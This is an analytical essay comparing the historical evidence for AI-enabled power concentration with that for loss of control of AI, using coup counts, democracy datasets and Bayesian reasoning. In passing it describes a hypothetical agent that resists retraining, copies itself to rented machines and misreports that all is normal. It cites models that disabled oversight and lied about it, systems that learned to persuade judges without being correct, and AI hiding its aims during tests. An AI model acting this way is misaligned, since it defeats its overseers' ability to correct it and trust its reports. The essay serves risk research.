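# Historical precedent as evidence about AI-enabled power concentration and loss of control of AI

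## Two AI threat models and the claim that only one has precedents

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe organise their work around threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause the catastrophe, by which steps, and under which conditions. Two threat models concern who ends up holding power. In power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. In loss of control, whose extreme form is AI takeover, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

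People have seized states by force many times, elected leaders have dismantled democracies from within, and companies have come to dominate whole markets, but no AI system has ever taken power from humans. Whether this difference makes power concentration the more serious worry, or at least the better supported one, depends on what counts as a precedent and what it is a precedent for.

### Two scenarios

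Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a short example of power concentration. Tensions with a rival country are rising, and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state argues that a commander-in-chief is entitled to have the robots obey, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will obey some illegal orders. If they are ordered to surround the legislature, there may be a coup without any soldier having agreed to it.

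The absence of soldiers makes this an AI-enabled coup, meaning an illegitimate seizure of a state by a few people who rely on AI instead of human supporters. Coup plotters have always needed other people, who can refuse. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than that of 2025, and better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. With such AI, an executive at an AI company could also seize power by giving military systems a secret loyalty, for instance, or a small group could do so by hacking robots that somebody else commands.

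*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, concerns a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. No government has that much power today, so even a coup in a very powerful state would be only a step towards such a world.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, lists three conditions for loss of control. An AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it access and opportunity. The propensity is the hardest to picture, because it can arise even if nobody sets out to build a hostile system. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went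 to the usual spot. It had learned an aim that produced the intended behavior during training but not after the coin moved. Developers can also reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In another experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the human judges more often, but their answers were not correct more often.

In a hypothetical case that combines these conditions, a company trains a highly capable agent to run its data centres and rewards it for uninterrupted service. The agent acquires a general tendency to prevent interruptions, including the engineers' attempts to retrain it. It can rent computing capacity and run code without asking because its job requires this. It copies itself to rented machines and reports that everything is normal. By the time the engineers notice, deleting any single copy would not get rid of the agent.

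Experts disagree about whether anything like this could happen. Some expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible.

They also disagree about what counts as loss of control, and the definition determines whether there are any precedents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found no consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which includes cases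 where they could later regain it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would, on its face, include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, and there are many precedents for that. At the other extreme, Stix and colleagues reserve "strict" loss of control for events as final as human extinction, which could not appear in any historical record. The claim discussed here concerns severe cases, in which people cannot regain control or can do so only through enormous sacrifice.

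The two threat models also overlap. The staff of 80,000 Hours see no clear distinction between power concentrated in humans and in AI systems, and expect many scenarios to involve some of both. For example, plotters might stage a coup using AI systems whose real aims they have misjudged. Forethought suggests that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves.

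### The claim and its three parts

The claim under examination is that power concentration deserves more credence than loss of control, or a lower evidentiary standard, because researchers can count coups, monopolies and cases of autocratization but cannot count AI takeovers. Autocratization is a substantial decline in a country's democratic qualities, whether or not democracy ends. Credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and an evidentiary standard is the amount and kind of evidence people require before they accept a claim or act on it.

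Few people claim outright that only one of the two threat models has precedents. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar argument. They argue that history points to large-scale harms such as democratic backsliding and concentration of power, and that these matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The concentration of power they have in mind is milder than a coup by robots. They also expect drastic interventions to make things worse if those interventions are premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, rejects, among other things, the idea that one can define a category of "speculative risk" and then give it low priority.

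The claim combines a historical fact with two inferences. People have seized power many times in history, and AI systems never have. The first inference is that what has happened more often in the past is more probable in future. The second is that society may act against power concentration on weaker evidence than it should demand before acting on loss of control.

A person can accept that only power concentration has precedents without inferring that loss of control is less likely or that it requires stronger evidence before anyone acts. Someone who passed the driving test this morning has no crashes on record, while a neighbour who has driven for twenty years has one. This doesn't show that the new driver is safer, because the new driver has had little opportunity to crash. How much evidence people require before acting also depends on more than how probable they think the danger is. People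 who think a crash on the next trip very improbable still wear seat belts, because wearing one takes almost no effort and a crash could kill them. And someone could think a coup and a loss of control equally probable, yet want firmer evidence before governments act on loss of control, because officials must be able to justify costly policies to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this kind of justification in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

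### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Car insurance, an example Narayanan and Kapoor also use, shows how a forecaster can derive a credence from a record of past cases. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the probability that a new customer, Maria, will crash in the coming year. The insurer looks up drivers in Maria's city. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case. Suppose 5% of them crashed in a year. This is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome within a reference class. Knowing nothing else about Maria, the insurer adopts a credence of 5%, called the prior because it comes before any further evidence.

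Then a device in Maria's car records frequent hard braking. Suppose 60% of drivers who later crash brake like that, compared with 20% of drivers who don't crash. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 60/20, or 3.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence. With $H$ for the hypothesis that Maria will crash and $E$ for the hard braking,

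$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}=\frac{0.6\times 0.05}{0.6\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.95}\approx 0.14$$

The insurer's credence rises from 5% to about 14%. Of 1,000 drivers, 50 will crash, and 30 of those brake hard. Of the other 950, 190 brake hard. So 30 of the 220 drivers who brake hard, or about 14%, will crash.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%.

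Only the ratio of the two braking figures affects the answer, so 6% and 2% would have given the same result. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged. If an AI takeover requires abilities that no past system had, we should expect to find no past takeovers whether or not future systems are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the absence of past takeovers is weak evidence of safety.

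The prior counts too. With a base rate of 0.5%, the same hard braking would have left the insurer at 1.5%.

### The reference class problem

Drivers in the same city are only one group the insurer could compare Maria with. She is also 41 years old, and a nurse who drives home after night shifts. Perhaps 3% of 41-year-olds crash in a year and 9% of night-shift workers do. After adjusting for her hard braking, the insurer would estimate her risk at about 8% if it started from the first rate and about 23% if it started from the second. Each of these base rates could be accurate. This is the reference class problem: one case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the counts alone do not determine which rate to use. Narrowing the class does not solve the problem, because each added detail leaves fewer cases to count. A class defined by everything known about Maria would contain only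 her, and there is no data yet on whether she will crash in the coming year.

The difficulty is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, but other accounts of probability face it as well, as Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Calling the number a credence does not avoid the problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023), which builds on Hájek's work, argues that the real difficulty is to understand which objective considerations ought to constrain the credence.

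Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might shift a car insurer's estimate of crash risk by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate, and here they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro: no country had done so as of 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, the estimates vary enormously. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) derived priors for human extinction by 2070 caused by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. The priors ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the reference classes.

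This problem also applies to power concentration. Suppose the head of state with the robots, from the earlier example, leads a long-established democracy. Successful coups have been common worldwide, with over 200 between 1950 and 2010 according to Forethought, but there have been almost none in mature democracies. No country has ever had an army of obedient machines, so there is no coup rate for such countries. A forecaster who applies the worldwide rate to this case is assuming that neither the democracy nor the robots make much difference, which may be right but cannot be established from the coup record.

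### Direct precedents, partial precedents and analogies

A direct precedent is a past event of the same kind as the one being forecast. A partial precedent matches one or more steps of a scenario but not all of it. The same event can be either, depending on the forecast. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a 1967 coup in which 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin. That coup is a direct precedent for a forecast of conventional coups but only a partial one for a forecast of an AI-enabled coup. It shows that a very small force can remove a president, but the plotters still had to find 60 willing people, the step that AI is supposed to make unnecessary.

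Loss of control also has partial precedents. The coin-collecting agent learned an aim that its trainers never intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory test in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that tracking precursors such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown can make risk assessment more concrete. The two cases match early steps of the loss-of-control scenario, but neither includes the step in which people try to regain control and fail.

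Analogies match a scenario less closely than precedents do. They share its general pattern, but none of its own steps took place. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence with cases from history and biology. Its subtitle calls them "historical analogies", which is a better name than "precedents" for most of them. They include Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztec Empire, the spread of rabbits in Australia, and the growth of the British East India Company from a trading firm into the ruler of large parts of India. Applying the Cortés case to AI means substituting an AI system for the Spaniards and humanity for the Aztecs, and the lesson is only as reliable as that substitution. The coup in Dahomey requires less substitution, because people seized the state there, as they would in an AI-enabled coup.

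Such analogies also don't establish how often these encounters end in domination. In every conquest the essay cites, the stronger party won. Calculating a base rate would also require counting the expeditions that failed and the introduced species that died out.

Conventional coups have hundreds of direct precedents, but a coup in which AI systems replace the human supporters has none, and neither does AI takeover. Contrasting the hundreds of past coups with the absence of AI takeovers therefore compares the familiar form of one threat with the extreme form of the other.

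## Putting both scenarios on the same scale and into steps

Suppose a town has had 40 kitchen fires and no electric-car fires, because nobody there owns an electric car yet. The fire service wants to know which kind of fire is more likely to burn down the whole town. The 40 fires show that kitchens catch fire, but none spread beyond a few houses, and the town has never burned down from either cause.

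Comparing a coup in one country with an AI takeover of the world is misleading in the same way. Neither a small group of people nor an AI system has ever gained lasting control of the world, and seizing one country falls far short of that. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, so whoever seized even the richest country's government would still face rivals with most of the world's income. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that the best strategy for world domination might be to stage a coup in the country that leads in AI and expand from there. The record of past coups doesn't show how often that expansion would succeed.

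### Three matched levels

Stix and colleagues place loss-of-control scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both axes also work for power concentration, and they suggest three levels at which to compare the threats:

- A local incident stays within one organisation, network or market, and people can reverse it. Executives might secretly make their company's AI systems favour them over the board, or an AI agent might copy itself to rented servers until engineers delete the copies.
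- In the seizure of one state, a few people or an AI system take over a national government. Other states remain, and the new regime may eventually fall.
- Under lasting global control, a few people or AI systems make all the important decisions in the world, and nobody else has a realistic way to remove them.

The top level differs from the "strict" loss of control that Stix and colleagues reserve for events like human extinction. A level defined by extinction would have no counterpart in power concentration, because a few people who wanted to rule the world would need others to rule. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the future. This endpoint fits both threats fairly well, although a dictator's inner circle would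 keep its influence, while nobody would after an AI takeover. The levels match outcomes only by reach and duration, so they can't be used to judge whether rule by a few people would be better or worse than rule by AI systems.

No historical case could fully match the top level. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Even a world government that lasted a century would therefore be only a partial precedent for permanent control.

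### The two threats in three steps

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reduce each threat to three steps. Both begin with people building superhuman AI. In the coup model, a small group controls the AI, which then seizes power for them. In the takeover model, the AI is power-seeking and misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend, and it then seizes power for itself.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes more precisely the AI that the first step requires. Such an AI outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands with reasonable accuracy what it could achieve by gaining power over people. No AI system has yet had these abilities to the degree needed to take over a state. Anyone who doubts that such AI will exist should lower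 their credence in both threats, though not necessarily by the same amount, since human plotters could do some of the work themselves and might manage with a less capable system.

The last step is also much the same in both models. If robots have surrounded the legislature, they are about as hard to stop whether they are obeying a general or acting on their own. Past coups are therefore relevant to AI takeover too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the 1973 Chilean coup as the historical analogue for a sudden takeover. That September, the military overthrew President Salvador Allende, ending 46 years of democratic rule. Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote six months earlier, but he could do little once the military defected. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years.

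Chin acknowledges the obvious difference that humans carried out the whole coup. The Chilean case, like the coup in Dahomey, is therefore only a partial precedent for either scenario, though it is closer to an AI-enabled coup than to loss of control of AI, because the plotters in an AI-enabled coup would still be human.

The models of the two scenarios differ mainly in their middle steps. For a coup, a small group has to gain control of the AI and be willing to misuse it. Forethought describes three ways to gain control: leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build in secret loyalties, or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Exclusive access has some precedent. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* reports that Anthropic limited its model Mythos to its own staff and a small set of other users because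 the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic did this to prevent misuse, but it shows that a few people can hold a powerful system that the public cannot use. Willingness to misuse power also has precedent, since generals have turned armies on their own governments many times.

An AI takeover can happen only if training produces a system with the wrong aims and people deploy it anyway. Carlsmith thinks this depends largely on whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. We can't answer that question from the history of human ambition, because it is mostly about engineering.

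Both threats could involve a system that behaves well in tests while hiding its aim. Forethought worries about military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup for whoever secretly controls them. Carlsmith worries about misaligned systems that behave well long after deployment because seizing power is not yet worth the risk of being caught. Evidence that testers miss hidden aims should therefore make us think both threats are more likely.

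### Which steps have precedents

The table below shows whether each step has a direct precedent, a partial one or none at each level. A precedent counts as partial if it lacks only one important element of the step, and as "none" if it lacks two or more. Each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, so the last step concerns only whether an AI force that already exists could seize power. The top row covers people who seize power without AI, for comparison.

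On 6 May 2010, US stock indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. A single large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms, none of which was seeking power. Chin uses this "Flash Crash" as an analogue for gradual loss of control because, although the crash took minutes, the move to automated trading had taken years.

| Step | Local incident | Seizure of one state | Lasting global control |
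|---|---|---|---|
| People seize power without AI | Direct: corporate takeovers | Direct: military coups | None |
| 1. People build superhuman AI (both models) | Direct: Mythos finds and exploits software flaws | Partial: hacking is only one of the abilities needed | None |
| 2. A small group controls it | Direct: restricted access to Mythos | Partial: the same restriction, but a weaker system than a coup needs | None |
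| 2. It is misaligned and power-seeking | Partial: models disabled oversight, but perhaps only to finish a task | None | None |
| 3. It seizes power for the group | Partial: corporate takeovers, but by people | Partial: coups, but with human soldiers | None |
| 3. It seizes power for itself | Partial: the Flash Crash, but without any aim of gaining power | Partial: coups, but with human soldiers | None |

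The right-hand column has no precedents for any actor, including people without AI. The only direct precedents in the middle column are for conventional coups. The marks for the two AI threats differ only in step 2, where power concentration has closer precedents at both lower levels. This advantage helps a forecaster estimate how likely a small group is to seize a state, but it is far smaller than the contrast between hundreds of coups and no AI takeovers.

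Some of the marks are open to dispute. A strict reader could say that a coup by human soldiers is no evidence of what machines could do, and change "partial" to "none" for both threats. It would be harder to justify counting the Chilean coup as a partial precedent for machines that obey a general but as no precedent for machines that obey nobody.

### What a complete pathway has to explain

Three steps are easy to compare, but Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can make it easy to overlook how many things must all go wrong. For example, "it seizes power" would in practice take a long series of events.

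Sienicki and Sienicki list the stages that a full account of a catastrophe would have to include: something dangerous begins, it has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and preservation and recovery fail. The stages may overlap or occur in another order, but each link between them needs its own evidence. Their analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities. It covers both harmful human use of AI and misaligned systems, so the same requirements apply to both threats.

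For the coup with robots at the legislature to lead to lasting global control, commanders must fail to override the robots, the rest of the armed forces and the public must fail to resist, and other countries must submit or fall. The plotters must then keep power permanently, through any rebellion, succession crisis or technical breakdown. Past coups provide evidence about resistance at home, much less about whether other countries would submit, and almost none about whether control would be permanent. A misaligned AI system in command of the same robots would face the same obstacles, so a forecaster who demands a full account of how it would overcome them should demand one for the human plotters too.

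### Too much detail and too few routes

A full account brings a danger of its own, because a detailed scenario can seem more probable than a vague one when it is actually less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the underlying principle the conjunction rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B)\le P(A)$$

Every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens, so adding B can never raise the probability. People often break this rule. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an experiment that the two psychologists ran with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and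 a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, presumably because the invasion gave them a reason for the diplomatic break. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky suggests that the same effect could make futurists' elaborate stories persuasive.

Details such as rising tensions, a hurried purchase and a vague rule about whom to obey make the robot coup easier to imagine, but they also make it less probable than the general claim that a few people will use AI to seize a state. The same is true of the scenario in which a data-centre agent copies itself to rented machines. People who judge probability by how easily they can imagine an event may overestimate coups more, since most people have seen footage of tanks in a capital and nobody has seen an AI takeover.

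The opposite error is to reject the bare statement because one detailed version of it is far-fetched. Chin illustrates sudden loss of control with a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. A critic who showed that this would never work would have ruled out only one route to AI takeover, and Chin says there may be others.

People are bad at allowing for routes that nobody has listed. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel and the ignition. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, report that when some branches are removed, people don't move all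 of those branches' probability to the branch for "all other" causes.

Both errors may come from anchoring. In a 1974 passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Kahneman attributes them to people starting from the probability of a single event and adjusting too little. Seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only about 48% of the time. If seven independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 52% of the time. Most people would guess too high in the first case and too low in the second.

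Carlsmith accepts that an estimate built from a fixed list of premises is a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. A system without all three of the properties Carlsmith lists might still seek power, for instance. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about gradual disempowerment. Let $E$ be a permanent outcome such as the loss of human influence, and $C$ a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

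$$P(E)=P(E\text{ and }C)+P(E\text{ and not }C)$$

The last term covers scenarios in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, without any disaster, until they can no longer take those decisions back. A forecaster who leaves this term out is assuming that its probability is zero.

Both three-step models describe a seizure of power, so they leave out this gradual route, as well as gradual forms of power concentration. 80,000 Hours expects that power could also become concentrated because a few people grow rich enough to bypass governments, or because most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson lists several ways to seize even a single country: military coups, the removal of checks and balances, and armed uprisings.

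The number of routes on each list can bias the comparison. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. A forecaster who lists coups, uprisings, monopolies and propaganda under power concentration, and only "AI takeover" under loss of control, may find power concentration more probable just because its list is longer.

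## Counting coups, democratic breakdowns and monopolies

Political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of past coups, and each compiler had to decide which events to leave out. These decisions can change the base rate of coups by a factor of almost four. Some also exclude the kinds of coup that AI might make easier.

### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt if the military or other elites within the state try, illegally and openly, to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners removed Mikhail Gorbachev from power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure.

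The definition excludes plots and rumours because they aren't open, and because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. It also excludes attempts by rebel armies, protesters and foreign invaders, because they come from outside the state. The list also omits self-coups, in which a leader who already holds office seizes powers that the constitution doesn't allow.

Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists, which gave them 1,259 alleged coups. They rejected almost two-thirds. They could not verify that 171 of the events had happened. Another 167 were mostly plots and rumours, 153 were rebel fighting and 52 were self-coups. Their final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or just under half, succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas had 145, and Europe had 12, four of which succeeded.

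These rules exclude two kinds of AI-enabled coup. Powell and Thyne would not count a head of state who orders robots to surround the legislature, because that person is already the sitting executive. They also would not count a takeover by the head of an AI company, who is outside the state. Their 457 attempts are closest to a third scenario, in which military officers use AI systems in place of troops, so a rate based on those attempts does not measure how often the first two kinds happen.

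### The count since 2010

Powell and Thyne have kept updating their list. *The World of Coups Since 1950* (Taylor, 2016) reported about 475 attempts as of July 2016, and Noon Post later gave a total of 492, 220 of them in Africa. On 29 August 2026, Powell added an attempt in Niger and announced that larger updates in the following weeks would bring substantial revisions, so the total, now close to 500, may change. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes the Niger case as a mutiny by young soldiers, and a mutiny belongs on the list only if the soldiers try to remove the country's leader.

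Most of the recent increase has been in Africa. According to Index on Censorship, Powell and Thyne recorded 13 attempts there from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. That is more than four attempts a year, compared with an average of 2.8 between 1950 and 2010. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports two more coups in late 2025, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and a failed attempt in Benin, all within eight weeks. Even so, the 1960s were worse, with 12 successful coups worldwide in both 1963 and 1966.

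Journalists and analysts can disagree about the number of coups even when the events are few, recent and well documented. In December 2025, The Standard's *Africa coups* (2025) listed ten successful coups in Africa in five years. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) counted eleven since 2020, including palace coups.

### A broader list

The *Coup d'État Project*, from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, includes more kinds of event. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt, from 1945 to early 2026. The table shows how the average number of coups per year depends on which events one counts.

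| What is counted | Years | Events | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne: successes | 1950–2010 | 227 | 3.7 |
| Powell and Thyne: all attempts | 1950–2010 | 457 | 7.5 |
| Cline Center: successes | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 5.8 |
| Cline Center: successes and failed attempts | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 10.9 |
| Cline Center: all events, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 14.3 |

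The highest rate is almost four times the lowest. The Cline Center's list also covers the years since 2010, when coups were rarer than in the 1960s, so the gap would probably be wider if both lists covered the same years. Including conspiracies also lowers the success rate of the Cline Center's coups from about 54% to 41%.

The totals also grow as researchers find older cases. The Cline Center's earlier version, which ran to the end of 2023, had 1,000 events. The current one covers just over two more years and has 161 more events, too many for all of them to have happened in that time. *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2025) added 94 events in a single release, most of which must have been older events that the list had missed.

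For rich democracies, how a coup is defined can matter more than hundreds of cases elsewhere. The Cline Center's list includes self-coups and counts one recent coup attempt in the United States, the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Powell and Thyne's rules give a count of zero, because the sitting president was not the target. The same difference arises for South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol tried and failed to impose martial law in December 2024. The broader list is the better starting point for the scenario in which a head of state misuses obedient robots, because it includes leaders who acted against their own constitutions.

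### How V-Dem identifies autocratization

Coups used to end more democracies than they do now. Treisman (2021) compared several datasets in *Is democracy in danger?* and found in all of them that democracies had come to break down less often through coups than through elected leaders dismantling them from within. This dismantling is harder to date than a coup because it may take years and no single step may look decisive.

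Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy using ratings from thousands of country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how free and fair elections are, and how free people are to speak and organise. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) look for years in which a country's score falls by more than 0.01. If the falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years, they record an episode of autocratization.

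Suppose a country's score drops from 0.70 to 0.66, then to 0.62 and then to 0.58. Each drop is small, but the total drop of 0.12 is large enough to count. If the decline had stopped at 0.62, the researchers would have treated it as a fluctuation.

A slow decline can take years to reach the threshold, and the researchers then backdate the episode to when the decline began. Cambodia was added only with the 2025 data, but its episode began in 2015. Counts for recent years therefore tend to be revised upward, so a small fall in the latest figures is weak evidence of improvement.

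Nord and colleagues report that 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005 and a record 50 in 2021. Sixteen of the 44 were already autocracies when the decline began, so counting them as threatened democracies would inflate the risk. The other 28 were democracies, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of them (54%).

### How many episodes end in breakdown, and how many are reversed

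That 54% probably understates how often these episodes end in breakdown, because most of them are unfinished. Of the 13 countries that are still democracies, eight joined the list only this year or last. The share is higher for past episodes. Over the last 30 years, about 78% of episodes that began in democracies led to a breakdown. This follows from the V-Dem Institute's figures, which show that countries restored democracy after 54% of breakdowns, or in 42% of all such episodes (42/54 ≈ 78%). Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of V-Dem research on a European Commission website, reports that only 11% of episodes since 1900 stopped before democracy broke down.

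*Why Democracies Survive* (2022) concludes the opposite, that between 1920 and 2019 backsliding was followed by survival more often than by breakdown. Both findings can be right, because V-Dem records an episode only after a large decline, and a researcher who also includes smaller declines will find many that went no further. Kaufman (2025) likewise points out that studies of outright collapse omit the much more numerous cases in which democracy deteriorated but survived.

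The yearly risk that a democracy breaks down also depends on how often these declines start:

$$P(\text{breakdown})=P(\text{decline starts})\times P(\text{breakdown}\mid\text{decline starts})$$

The second factor is high in V-Dem's data, but the first is low. *How democracies prevail* (2021) found that democracies have been good at avoiding such declines altogether since 1900, although less so since the end of the Cold War. Quoting the 78% as the risk facing an average democracy leaves out the first factor.

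Many democratic breakdowns don't last. Between 1900 and 2023, 46% of the declines that began in democracies were reversed after democracy had broken down, usually within about five years of the start of the decline. This is evidence against assuming that seizing one state leads to lasting control. It provides little evidence about rulers who no longer need soldiers, officials or taxpayers to cooperate.

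V-Dem relies on expert opinion. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes an objection by the political scientists Little and Meng that experts may have become stricter over time, which could have lowered some countries' scores even where nothing had changed. The number of breakdowns also depends heavily on the measure used. For 2000 to 2018, Treisman's draft counts 40 using V-Dem's classification but only 22 using Polity, another long-running set of democracy ratings.

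### Rich, long-established democracies

Most of these cases come from countries unlike those where companies are building the most advanced AI. The United States is rich and has been a democracy for a long time. China, the other leading AI country, is not a democracy, so only the record of coups against autocrats applies to it.

Adam Przeworski and colleagues argued in 2000 that countries become democratic more or less at random, whatever their income, but that richer democracies then survive. Epstein and O'Halloran retested this in *Democratic Transitions* and disputed the first claim, finding that rising income does make a transition to democracy more likely. In Przeworski and colleagues' data, the richest country to lose its democracy was Argentina in the 1970s, with an income of about $6,000 per person in 1985 prices.

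Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, finds that democracies with more wealth and long-established institutions are more likely to survive, and that the probability of a breakdown in the United States is extremely low. According to the 2021 draft of that article, leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy had ever failed with an income above about $26,000 per person, in 2011 prices, or after surviving more than 52 years.

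A rough calculation shows what happens to the worldwide rate when a forecaster narrows the class to countries that meet both conditions. V-Dem classified a little over half of the world's countries as democracies during most of the period from 2000 to 2018, or about 95 in a typical year. Over 19 years, that makes about 1,800 country-years, meaning one country observed for one year. With 40 breakdowns, the annual rate was

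$$\frac{40}{95\times 19}\approx 2.2\%$$

About 20 countries were both rich and long-established democracies for most of that time, including the United States, Canada, Australia and most of Western Europe. They contribute about 380 country-years. At the worldwide rate, about eight of them would have been expected to break down, but none did. The chance of no breakdowns at that rate is about 1 in 5,000, so this group is safer than the average democracy.

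It is much harder to say how much safer. If the true risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of no breakdowns in 380 country-years would be 68%. If it were 0.01%, the chance would be 96%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, although one risk is ten times the other. There are formulas for estimating a rate from zero cases, but their results depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

The cut-offs are also a problem, because a line drawn just above the richest democracy that ever failed will have no failures above it. The line has also moved. Argentina's $6,000 is roughly $13,000 in 2011 prices. In an article for Good Authority, Treisman put the limits at $22,000 and 65 years, and the $26,000 in the draft comes from Hungary, whose democracy broke down in 2018 according to two of the datasets. A rule that has to be revised when an exception appears does not justify very confident forecasts.

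Treisman also used a statistical model that needs no cut-off. It estimates how the risk of breakdown changed with income, growth, years of democracy and other factors in all democracies, then calculates the risk for a country like the United States. With V-Dem's definition of democracy, the annual risk is 0.07%, about one-thirtieth of the worldwide rate. It is 0.04% with Polity, 0.6% with the ratings of the non-profit Freedom House, and 0.00002% with a fourth dataset. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. The highest is 30,000 times the lowest, and all of them extrapolate from democracies that were poorer, younger or both. A simpler version of the model, based only on income and state capacity, predicted 19 breakdowns for 2000 to 2018 using V-Dem's definition, fewer than half the actual 40.

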